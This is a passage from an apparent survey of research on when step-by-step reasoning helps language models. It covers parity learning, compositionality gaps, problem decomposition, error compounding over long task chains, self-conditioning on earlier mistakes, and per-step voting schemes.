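Steps may also help with a question such as "What is the climate of France's capital?", but joint dependence does not explain why, because each link involves only one earlier fact. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) bases its explanation on which facts appear together in the training data. An encyclopedia article about France gives its capital but probably not the capital's climate, which is in the article about Paris. If the model first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use two connections that appear often in the training data instead of one that appears rarely or never.

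They proved this for a simple case, a chain of variables in which each influences the next and the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. If the training objective also slightly favours even probabilities, the best possible model treats all values as equally likely when asked directly about two variables it never saw together. Its estimate is closer to the truth, on average, when it works through the variables in between.

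The researchers built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables and a random network of influences among them. For each world, they generated a million training samples. Each sample listed the values of a few variables close together in the network, with some left out at random. The researchers also picked 25 pairs of strongly related variables in each world and made sure the two variables in a pair never appeared in the same sample.

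They then trained a small transformer from scratch on each world and had it estimate the probability that one variable in such a pair had a certain value, given the value of the other. The model either answered directly or first wrote down values for other variables. In one version the researchers chose a set of variables that linked the pair, and in another the model chose which variables to use.

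The model came much closer to the true probabilities when it worked through relevant variables step by step, and it did about as well when it chose those variables itself as when the researchers chose them. Steps through irrelevant variables did not help. When the model answered directly, it tended to give the overall frequency of the value it was asked about, as if the other variable had no influence. A model trained on complete samples, including the 25 pairs, needed over three times as much training to answer directly as well as a model that was trained on local data and used steps.

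The steps did not help when the model had seen the two variables together in training. Its direct answers for such pairs were almost exact, with a mean squared error of 0.003 or 0.004 on probabilities between 0 and 1. Steps also made little difference when each sample contained nearly all the variables, even for the pairs that the researchers had kept apart. When the samples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, steps failed because the model had not learned any reliable links between variables that it could combine.

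The benefit came from averaging ten chains for each question. With only a few chains, the error was high because the model can pick an unlikely intermediate value and continue from it. The steps removed a consistent error but added variation between runs, which suggests that easier steps don't always make a model's reasoning more predictable.

This explanation complements the one based on joint dependence. A model can easily learn a direct link between the Louvre and Europe from text that mentions both, because the link has a low order, but a model that has never seen them together may still need to go through Paris and France. Conversely, a model can see all 16 bits and the answer together in every example and still fail to learn the parity. The artificial worlds are much simpler than human language, and they contain no abstract concepts or general rules that might give a model another way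 to connect things it has not seen together.

### Hard for the network or hard for everyone

Neural networks struggle with hidden parity, but Gaussian elimination, a method from school algebra, solves it easily. Each position is assigned an unknown that is 1 if the position is relevant and 0 if it is not. Each training example then becomes an equation for whether the sum of the unknowns at the positions holding a 1 is odd or even. Gaussian elimination combines these equations to remove one unknown at a time, and with 16 bits, 16 independent examples are enough to find all the unknowns. As Kim and Suzuki point out, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of bits, d, and the computation in proportion to d³.

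The difficulty therefore comes from the learning method. Gaussian elimination compares examples with one another, whereas the networks in these proofs process each example separately and learn from the average. Wies and colleagues acknowledge that the limit does not cover networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. Other researchers had shown that this method can learn parities efficiently with an elaborate choice of starting weights.

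Gaussian elimination works only if every answer is correct. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a set of 25 examples has no errors about 7% of the time, so one could keep trying new sets until one has no errors. For a set of 250 examples, the chance is about four in a trillion. Theorists believe that no efficient method can learn parity from noisy answers. Tsilivis and colleagues tested a small network on inputs of 25 bits, 12 of them relevant, with 10% of the answers flipped. The network failed when trained directly, but succeeded when its inputs at first included the correct partial parities, which the researchers gradually replaced with zeros.

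Wies and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a network can efficiently learn any problem in P if the training text includes the output of every gate in a circuit that solves it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems are impossible for any efficient method to learn from inputs and answers alone, so the difficulty of learning them without steps is not specific to gradient descent.

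### Where the intermediate answers come from

In all these comparisons, the learner with steps has more information than the learner without them. To write the partial parities into the training text, someone has to know which bits are relevant, which the other learner has to discover. The proofs show that a network can efficiently learn a good decomposition when given one, but finding one may be as hard as the original problem. In the parity proof by Wies and colleagues, the number of intermediate answers also grows in proportion to the input's length, and they leave open whether a fixed number would give a similar advantage.

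Reinforcement learning can reduce the help a network needs. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a transformer can learn the steps of a parity from rewards instead of worked examples. In the proof, the reward checks each step against its correct value, so whoever designs it must already know the steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a model trains on a mix of sequences before reinforcement learning. Some sequences include intermediate calculations and the rest contain only the bits and their parity, so someone still has to supply the steps, but not for every example.

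Rewarding only the final answer provides the least help, and it is closest to how reasoning models such as R1-Zero were trained. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) shows that such a reward can produce step-by-step reasoning if the training data is suitable. Large language models also start by learning from a great deal of human writing, which includes worked solutions to many common kinds of problem but may include none for an unfamiliar one.

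## When the sub-problems are no easier than the whole

In the proofs about parity, the model is given a good way to split the problem. A model without that help has to find its own, and for some problems finding it is nearly all of the work. One example is factoring 8,051, which is the product of two primes. The obvious plan is to find one prime and then divide by it, but the first step is as hard as the original problem.

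Another plan starts from the next square number above 8,051, which is 90² = 8,100. The difference is 49, or 7², so 8,051 = 90² − 7². Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), the factors are 83 and 97. Every step is easy arithmetic. The hard part is thinking of using a difference of squares, which has to happen before the first step.

One can also break the search for a factor into small steps by dividing by each prime in turn. Each division is easy, and the 23rd, by 83, succeeds. The better plan depends on the number. For 8,077, which is 41 × 197, the 13th division succeeds, but a search for a difference of squares has to try 30 squares, from 90² to 119², and only the last one works. For the product of two suitably chosen primes with hundreds of digits, neither search would finish in practice.

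Sub-problems may be no easier than the whole problem, and even when easier ones exist, a model may not find them. Researchers have found several reasons for this in experiments with language models.

### A split has to suit the solver

Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, studied how to split small programming tasks into steps. In each task, a system gets a few example inputs with their outputs and has to write a program that turns each input into its output. In one task, the program must turn the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 into 14, 4. The reference solution subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. One neural network, the decomposer, predicts what the list should look like after the next instruction, here 7, −1, 2, −2, −1. A second network, the synthesizer, writes an instruction to produce that list.

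Earlier systems trained the decomposer to copy the intermediate lists in the reference solutions, but a nearly correct copy can be useless. Suppose the decomposer predicts 7, 0, 2, 3, −1. Three of the five numbers match the reference, but no available instruction can produce this list, because the instruction would have to turn one of the two 1s into 0 and the other into −1.

Zenkner and colleagues added a second training signal, which rewarded the decomposer for lists that made the synthesizer more likely to write the correct instruction. They did not change the synthesizer. On Deepcoder, a set of list-processing tasks, the new decomposer's lists matched the reference far less often, but the system solved more tasks.

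| Result on Deepcoder | Decomposer trained only to copy | Decomposer also trained on the synthesizer's results |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate list matches the reference | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Synthesizer writes the correct instruction | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| System solves the whole task | 66.5% | 73.6% |

A second set of list tasks gave a similar gain, from 58.5% to 64.9%. On a third set, Robustfill, both decomposers reached 94.1%. Robustfill programs build text from left to right, so each step has to produce the next part of the text. The researchers included these tasks as a control, because a gain that came from choosing better among several possible splits should disappear where there is little to choose.

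The reference splits worked well. When the synthesizer received the exact reference lists, the system solved 94.7% of the Deepcoder tasks, far more than with either decomposer. Even so, in each run of 2,000 tasks, the system solved about 63 with the new decomposer that it did not solve with the reference lists, almost always through a different program. How easy a step is therefore depends partly on the model that has to carry it out.

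However, easy sub-problems are not enough to make a decomposition good. When the researchers removed the copying objective and kept only the reward, the decomposer learned to produce meaningless lists that the synthesizer could handle in training, and the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks. Most of these results come from networks with only three layers. In a single run with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the system solved 69 of 200 tasks when trained with the reward, compared with 61 after the same amount of further copying.

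### When the model lacks a fact

The question "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" splits naturally into three steps: listing the founding members, naming their capitals, and picking the northernmost. But the split adds no facts, so it can't help a model that doesn't know one of the capitals.

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tried to separate poor planning from missing knowledge. They prepared sub-questions for each of 1,433 questions and checked every set by hand. Nine models then answered each question in three ways, without looking anything up: all at once, by working through the sub-questions in one response, and by answering the sub-questions one at a time in separate calls.

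Smaller models often became much more accurate when given the sub-questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rose from 31.7% to 58.5% on one set of questions when it received all the sub-questions at once. For the three strongest models, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, receiving the sub-questions changed accuracy by between −8.1 and +5.0 points. GPT-5.1 lost the most on the hardest set, falling from 53.9% to 46.1% when it had to answer each sub-question in a separate call.

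GPT-5.1 is a reasoning model, and the researchers ran it at medium reasoning effort, so it could split a question itself before giving its supposedly direct answer. For this model, the experiment therefore compares a supplied split with whatever the model did on its own.

Madhwal and colleagues looked at the questions on which the two strongest models changed their answer when given all the sub-questions. For GPT-5.1, the split turned a wrong answer into a right one in 15.3% of these cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 17.6%. In the other 67.1%, both answers were wrong. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost the same. The researchers attribute the cases with two wrong answers to gaps in knowledge, but some may have other causes. For example, one question is about the area of the most populous city in Punjab, which could be the Indian state or the Pakistani province.

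The cases where splitting a question turned a right answer into a wrong one are harder to explain, because the questions were split correctly. When researchers asked for the birth date of the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier*, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly gave 5 August 1948, Larry Elmore's birthday. When it had to name the artist first, it named Keith Parkinson and gave his birthday. Asked for the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park, it correctly named the Wilshire Grand Center. When it had to name the state first, it correctly named California but then gave the Salesforce Tower.

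Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the correct direct answers came from shortcuts that link the question to its answer without the facts in between. Chance could also explain some of them. Splitting the questions corrected about as many answers as it made wrong, as one would expect if changing the prompt only disturbed answers that were already uncertain.

Even when splitting a question into steps doesn't improve the answer, it can help catch errors, because the direct answer is more suspect if the step-by-step answer disagrees with it. On one set of questions, comparing the two answers from Llama-3.3-70B flagged 90% of its wrong direct answers, while asking the model whether it was sure flagged only 37%.

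### Knowing the parts but not the whole

A model can also answer every sub-question correctly and still get the full question wrong. In 2022 Press and colleagues measured how often this happens and called it the compositionality gap. The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it answers correctly. Suppose a model can correctly say who wrote each of 100 books and when each writer was born. If it gets 40 wrong when asked in a single question for the birth year of a book's author, the gap is 40%.

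*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the measurement with newer models on four tasks, with 100 examples each. One was the book task. The others were naming the capital of the country a park is in, giving the Spanish for a word's opposite, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
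| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% |

In these tasks the pieces are easier than the whole, as the first premise requires, but the models don't always use them. Increasing model size narrows the gap up to a point, but the gap was no smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters than for the Llama 3 model with 70 billion. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, enough to name the author before giving the year, while the other models had to answer at once. This extra writing closed part of the gap, more for OpenAI's models than for DeepSeek's. OpenAI publishes little about how it builds its models, so the difference between GPT-4o and o4-mini may have other causes.

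Khandelwal and Pavlick studied how a Llama 3 model combines two facts without writing out any steps. They used the logit lens, which translates the internal state at each layer into the words it most resembles. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite showed up clearly in the layers before the answer. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the lens showed no sign of the director. The model seems to have gone straight from the film to the year, much as Gemini may have gone from *The Savage Frontier* to Elmore's birthday. A model that has learned such a direct link may not have learned the two separate facts as well. If so, even a correct split makes the model use those facts instead of the more reliable link.

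Other models fail to combine facts because the facts did not appear together in pretraining. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports this for questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For people in a held-out group, models that could name the friend and give the friend's birthday still rarely answered the combined question correctly.

The gap can persist even when the model's context contains the relevant facts. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models answered both sub-questions correctly but got the full question wrong in up to 18% of cases. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested systems that search for documents in several rounds to answer scientific questions. On average, the model's context already contained the evidence for the right answer in 87.3% of the cases it got wrong.

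### Tasks that are hard to put into words

People can recognise a face without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out, and describing it can make them worse at recognising it. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether chains of thought harm language models' performance on six tasks where psychologists had found that deliberation harms people's.

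One task used artificial grammars, which are rules for which letters can follow which. In each problem, a model saw 15 strings from one grammar and had to judge whether a new string fit the same grammar. The strings that didn't fit differed from one that did by a single letter. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it wrote a chain of thought. Six of the seven other models also did worse with a chain of thought, though some were close to guessing either way. The seventh, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did slightly better.

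On a sample of these problems, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning. This is the largest difference in the study, but it is between two different models, so the drop in GPT-4o's own score when it uses reasoning is better evidence.

Chains of thought also lowered the accuracy of all six models when they had to find a matching face among five with the same verbal description. In another task, models had to learn labels that followed a simple rule with some exceptions. With a chain of thought, they needed up to 331% more rounds of practice to learn every label.

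Models did not follow the human pattern on the other three tasks. People choose badly when they deliberate over options with many features, probably because they can't keep all the features in mind. A model has the whole list in its context, and chains of thought improved its choices. In the version published in 2025, the effects on these three tasks were mixed. So knowing that people do worse on a task when they think about it is only a rough guide to where a model will have trouble.

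A chain of thought changes the grammar task because the model has to state a rule to justify its decision in words. Working out a grammar's rules from 15 strings is harder than classifying one more string directly, which only requires some internal measure of how well the string fits the examples.

### Three sources of error in finding hidden rules

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) had models state such rules outright. They invented variants of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game, each mixing ordinary rules with special ones, such as a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The models had to work out the rules from short records of play.

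Most models found more than 90% of the ordinary rules, but reasoning models did worse than non-reasoning models on the special ones. For one special rule in chess, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 55% to 65% of the time, and the reasoning models less than 25%. However, the reasoning and non-reasoning models were not well matched. The DeepSeek reasoning model had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

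Jin and colleagues describe reasoning as a series of corrections to a guess. In their simplified model, the error after step k is

e_k = (1 − γα) e_{k−1} − γε.

Here α, between −1 and 1, measures how well the sub-question at that step targets the remaining error in the guess. ε is the random mistake in answering the sub-question, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how far the answer moves the guess. With γ at 0.5, a perfectly chosen sub-question (α = 1) halves the remaining error. An irrelevant one (α = 0) leaves that error unchanged and adds a new mistake. A misleading one with α = −0.5 increases the remaining error by a quarter, even if the model answers it perfectly.

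The model can therefore fail by asking the wrong sub-question, answering a sub-question wrongly, or stopping at the wrong point. Stopping too late is an error because the formula also implies that, beyond some length, further steps do harm. Two people read the failed chains of three reasoning models and assigned each failure to one of these three causes.

| Source of error | Share of failures, across games and models |
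|---|---|
| Wrong sub-question | 3% to 14% |
| Wrong answer to a sub-question | 79% to 95% |
| Stopping too early or too late | 1% to 8% |

The main difficulty in these games was thus usually carrying out the steps rather than choosing how to split the problem. The most common mistake, which made up 40% to 61% of all failures, was doing arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits. Reinforcement learning on mathematics might encourage this mistake, but the study did not test that.

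Better steps removed much of the harm. The researchers gave the models a template for listing the relevant objects, proposing rules and checking the rules against new cases, along with worked examples without arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together, these changes improved accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%, and the reasoning models then outperformed the non-reasoning models in most games. So a task may still have a useful decomposition even if free-form steps give bad results.

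### How common the harm is in newer models

Many current models can run with or without a chain of thought, and comparing the same model in both modes is cleaner than comparing two separate models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) made this comparison on tasks involving the individual characters of a text. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without a chain of thought and lower with it. For Google's Gemma4-31B, a chain of thought made almost no difference on four tasks that the model already did nearly perfectly.

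*BrainBench* (2026) found that longer reasoning helped models with commonsense questions about what a speaker meant, but hurt on some trick questions where their first answer had been right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that a moderate amount of reasoning worked best on questions about what other people know or believe, and that long chains were associated with wrong answers. Limiting the length improved the results, which suggests that length itself caused some of the errors, though difficult questions may also produce both long chains and errors.

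*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that reasoning did almost no harm on the American law school admission test, which tests formal argument. On an official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.7% with reasoning and 93.5% without, and reasoning did not turn a right answer into a wrong one for either of the two models tested. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4's score by 3.9 points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading comprehension. The benefit is largest where the task has explicit premises that a model can work through in words, and smaller where the answer depends more on recognising something.

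### Writing the subgoals into the question

In the studies so far, splitting a problem usually changed how the model worked. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the question in *Same Task, Different Statement*. They had a language model rewrite 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming so that each spelled out its intermediate goals but not their answers. Eight models then solved both versions with the same chain-of-thought prompt.

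The rewritten problems were somewhat easier on average, with 60.5% solved instead of 56.0%. That 4.5-point gain is the net result of larger changes in both directions. At least one of the two versions was solved for 68.2% of the problems, so about 12% were solved only with the subgoals and about 8% only without them.

| Model | Original solved | Rewritten solved | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
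| GPT-4o-mini | 43.7% | 63.0% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% | 48.9% | 17.1% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.4% | 64.4% | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.6% | 60.9% | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| Average of all eight models | 56.0% | 60.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% |

Any rewording can change whether a model answers correctly, and each model attempted each version only once. For GPT-4o-mini, a control shows that the subgoals had an effect beyond that of rewording. Given the original and five ordinary paraphrases of each problem, the model got at least one of the six right for 60.3% of problems. It got at least one right for 67.3% when given only the original and the version with subgoals.

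Accuracy rose most when the task was to choose among given options (16.7 points) or to find or filter items (8.7 points).

Zhang and colleagues also tested two other kinds of rewriting: one removed irrelevant detail, and the other presented the task as a different type of problem. GPT-4o could produce all of these versions, but it was poor at telling which one a problem needed. When it decided for itself whether and how to rewrite new problems, accuracy on the ones it rewrote fell by 5.6 points. When it also received a table of which kind of rewriting had helped which type of problem, accuracy on the problems it rewrote rose by 11.0 points.

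### Do stronger models find better splits?

If the difficulty lies in finding the right split, better models might find it, and there is some evidence for this. Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B split 120 of their questions and judged 103 of the splits valid. They consider weaker models less dependable, but they audited only this one, so the result does not show whether stronger models split questions better. The wording of these questions also makes most of the split clear. "When was the artist who did the cover art born?" contains both steps, while nothing in the number 8,051 suggests writing it as 90² − 7².

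The indirect evidence is that strong models gain less from splits that someone else supplies. Zhang and colleagues found this for most of their models, and Madhwal and colleagues found it for theirs. Training can also reduce the gain. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (Wei, Lawrie and colleagues, 2022) tested older models on questions about a text, given either whole or as a series of sub-questions. The sub-questions helped models that had no training on such questions, but after 100 to 500 training examples, models did better with the whole question. In a sample of 50 errors made with sub-questions, 40% came from a wrong answer to an earlier sub-question. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to decompose the questions internally. The models could also have learned direct links, such as from a film to its director's birth year.

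A strong model may also gain little from splitting a problem because its remaining errors have a different cause. When GPT-5.1's answers disagreed, both were wrong two thirds of the time. If the model lacks a fact it needs, even a perfect split leaves it with a question it cannot answer.

Mathematics offers more direct evidence. A proof breaks a claim into steps that are each easy to check, but finding those steps is nearly all of the difficulty in proving an open conjecture. AI systems proved the conjecture in algebra in November 2026, which shows that the best of them can find steps that mathematicians had not found.

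Reasoning models also don't need to find the right split on the first attempt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, counted how often models started a mathematics problem on a wrong path, changed course and reached the right answer. Six models without reasoning training each did this fewer than 45 times in 4,800 attempts, while four reasoning models each did it more than 600 times.

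## How errors add up over many steps, and how they can be caught

A reasoning model that abandons a wrong path still has to carry out the right one without a mistake. The third premise, that a model which usually gets each easy step right will usually get the answer right, is true of short chains but can fail for long ones. A model that gets 99% of its steps right completes ten in a row without an error 90% of the time, but a hundred in a row only 37% of the time.

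### The step accuracy a chain needs

If a model gets each step of a chain right with probability p, the chance that it gets all n steps right is pⁿ. This formula assumes that p is the same at every step, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake.

Suppose the model would solve the same problem with probability P if it answered directly. Working in steps is more likely to succeed only if pⁿ is greater than P, so p has to be greater than the nth root of P.

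| Accuracy of the direct answer | Step accuracy needed for 3 steps | For 10 steps | For 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.4% | 79.4% | 97.7% |
| 50% | 79.4% | 93.3% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

To stay equally accurate, a chain with twice as many steps needs roughly half the error rate per step. Splitting one step into two therefore helps only if each new step has less than about half the error rate of the original. This limits how finely a problem can usefully be divided.

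Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to ask how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success, s. The answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. This gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the longest manageable task ten times as long, though on a test of single steps it looks as if progress has nearly stopped.

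Some results follow the compounding formula fairly closely. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), one model had to identify a target among N abstracts by questioning another model. A good question halves the set, so a game takes about log₂ N rounds. Across five models, the overall win rate fell from 95% with four abstracts to 55% with 1,024, and each extra round reduced it by about 7% of its previous value. The study did not test whether errors in different rounds were independent.

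### Step accuracy inside a long task

A model can fail a long task because it doesn't know what to do next, or because it makes a slip while doing it. To study only the slips, Sinha and colleagues gave each model the plan and all the knowledge it needed. The model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, it was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to −18.

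The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them give each total without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, that chance would have been 86%.

The models became less accurate on individual turns as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so the decline doesn't come from counting old errors again. The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, but they began to fail when they had to do both and keep a running total.

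A model's accuracy on a step in isolation can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on that step within a task. GPT-4o's results in the test by Yang and colleagues also suggest this. It succeeded 97% of the time with one operation, so the formula predicts 78% with eight, but it reached only 56%.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, put the same steps in a short task and a long one. Each task starts with a single digit and repeatedly multiplies the current value by one listed number and adds another. The short task has 24 steps, and the long one has the same 24 followed by 24 more. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued. The share of runs with all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points below what a constant error rate would have produced.

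A second reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, lost more accuracy on its first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. In both models, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt contributed most to the drop, although for gpt-oss-20b they explained only about half of it. In small reasoning models, at least, step accuracy changes with task length, so a measurement from short tasks can't be applied to long ones.

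Different parts of a step can also fail at different rates. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records without written reasoning. For each record, the model had to write a running count, add two numbers, and say whether the record had appeared before. Over 20 runs, it never got the count wrong, and its error rate on the additions stayed fairly steady at 0.4% to 0.5%. Its error rate in recognising repeats rose from 0.19% in the first half of the task to about 1.1% in the second, partly because some of the later repeats were of records that had appeared much earlier.

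Averages over many tasks can hide how the failure rate changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord considered a model in which AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success. Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, but Zhao proves that the data cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern.

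Suppose that half of all tasks have an error rate of 1% per step and the other half 10%. The overall error rate at the first step is 5.5%. Among attempts that are still correct after 20 steps, the error rate at the next step is only 2.2%. The rate falls because most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed, not because any task has become easier. The compounding formula also underestimates how many attempts succeed when tasks differ in this way. Using the average step accuracy of 94.5%, it predicts that 32% of attempts are still correct after 20 steps, but the actual figure is 47%.

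### Errors that lead to more errors

Turn accuracy in the running-sum task could have fallen because the context grew longer or because of the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's previous answers so that every earlier total was correct in some versions and a chosen share was wrong in others.

With a fully correct record, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more errors into the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model has learned to continue text in the way it has gone so far, so mistakes in the record make further mistakes more likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but errors in the record still made them less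 accurate.

Other experiments support this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. A model may make several errors on a hard problem for the same reason, so this difference alone doesn't show that one error causes another. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by editing the model's earlier answers, and finds that corrupting them lowers later accuracy more than correcting them raises it. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), errors in earlier turns led models to make mistakes even on problems where they had at first been confident.

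Self-conditioning matters because it makes it harder for a model to recover from a mistake. It does not change the chance of a flawless chain, which is the accuracy of the first step, times the accuracy of the second step given a correct first step, and so on. That chance does not depend on what the model does after a mistake. This version of the formula does not require the steps to be independent or p to be constant.

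Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each turn. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect, and instructing models to check their earlier totals did not fully remove it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. Self-conditioning also declined when the researchers showed models without such training only the most recent turns.

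Reasoning also let models add many more numbers in one turn. Without it, even the largest models tested could not reliably handle more than six words at once. The next table gives the most numbers that each of four reasoning models from 2025 could add with at least 80% accuracy, and the step accuracy that the horizon formula implies.

| Model | Numbers added in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
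| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 managed five times as many additions as Claude 4 Sonnet, though its implied accuracy per step was only 0.04 percentage points higher. These accuracy estimates count each addition as one step and assume that no errors were corrected, but the models were free to group the numbers or check their work.

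Later models still struggled when a long task also required planning. Each of the 2,500 problems in *LongCoT* links many steps that the best models can do separately. When the benchmark appeared in early 2026, GPT-5.2 had the top score, 9.8%. The models had to plan the order of the steps themselves, so their failures include bad plans as well as mistakes in individual steps.

Deleting earlier reasoning does not always help. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 32-character code, through 196 calls to simple tools. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. With its earlier reasoning in the context, the model produced the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that finished on one provider's servers. When the software removed that reasoning,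 the success rate fell sharply.

The 62% success rate among finished runs implies an accuracy of 99.75% per step. Another 71 runs on those servers produced no code, and counting them as failures lowers the implied accuracy to 99.2%. The errors were not purely random, because seven long runs skipped the same eight of the function's 64 rounds, which no successful run did.

### How often models repair their mistakes

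The compounding formula assumes that errors are never repaired, so it is too pessimistic for a model that notices and fixes some of its own. If the model repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage, its effective step accuracy rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. At a step accuracy of 99%, repairing a quarter of the errors raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 47%, and repairing four fifths raises it to 82%.

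Reasoning models can recover from a large share of errors inserted into their work. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into chains of thought for mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B went back and recovered in 42.7% of cases on school problems and 81.9% on a harder set. DeepSeek's R1 models rarely corrected the mistake openly, but on the school problems they still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the mistake stayed in the text.

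These figures probably overstate how well models repair their own errors, because an inserted mistake can fall on a step that is easy for the model, while its own mistakes tend to come at hard ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) studied failures that arose naturally. On a set of visual puzzles, reasoning models reached the right answer in 23.0% of attempts that contained at least one detected failure. They recovered two to three times as often as models without reasoning training on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on one logic test.

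Mistakes are even harder to repair once they have had consequences outside the text. An agent that has booked the wrong flight must cancel it as well as book the right one. *SecondChance* (2026) tests agents in simulated software environments. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% when given a repair plan. Some models often corrected the original error but never completed the recovery.

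### Voting on every step

A system outside the model can also catch the model's errors, and short steps make this easier because the system can check each one before going on. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that tried to solve the whole puzzle in one response usually failed with more than five or six disks.

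The MAKER system uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model outputs the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats each call until one output has appeared k more times than any other. It then passes that move and position to the next call and discards everything else.

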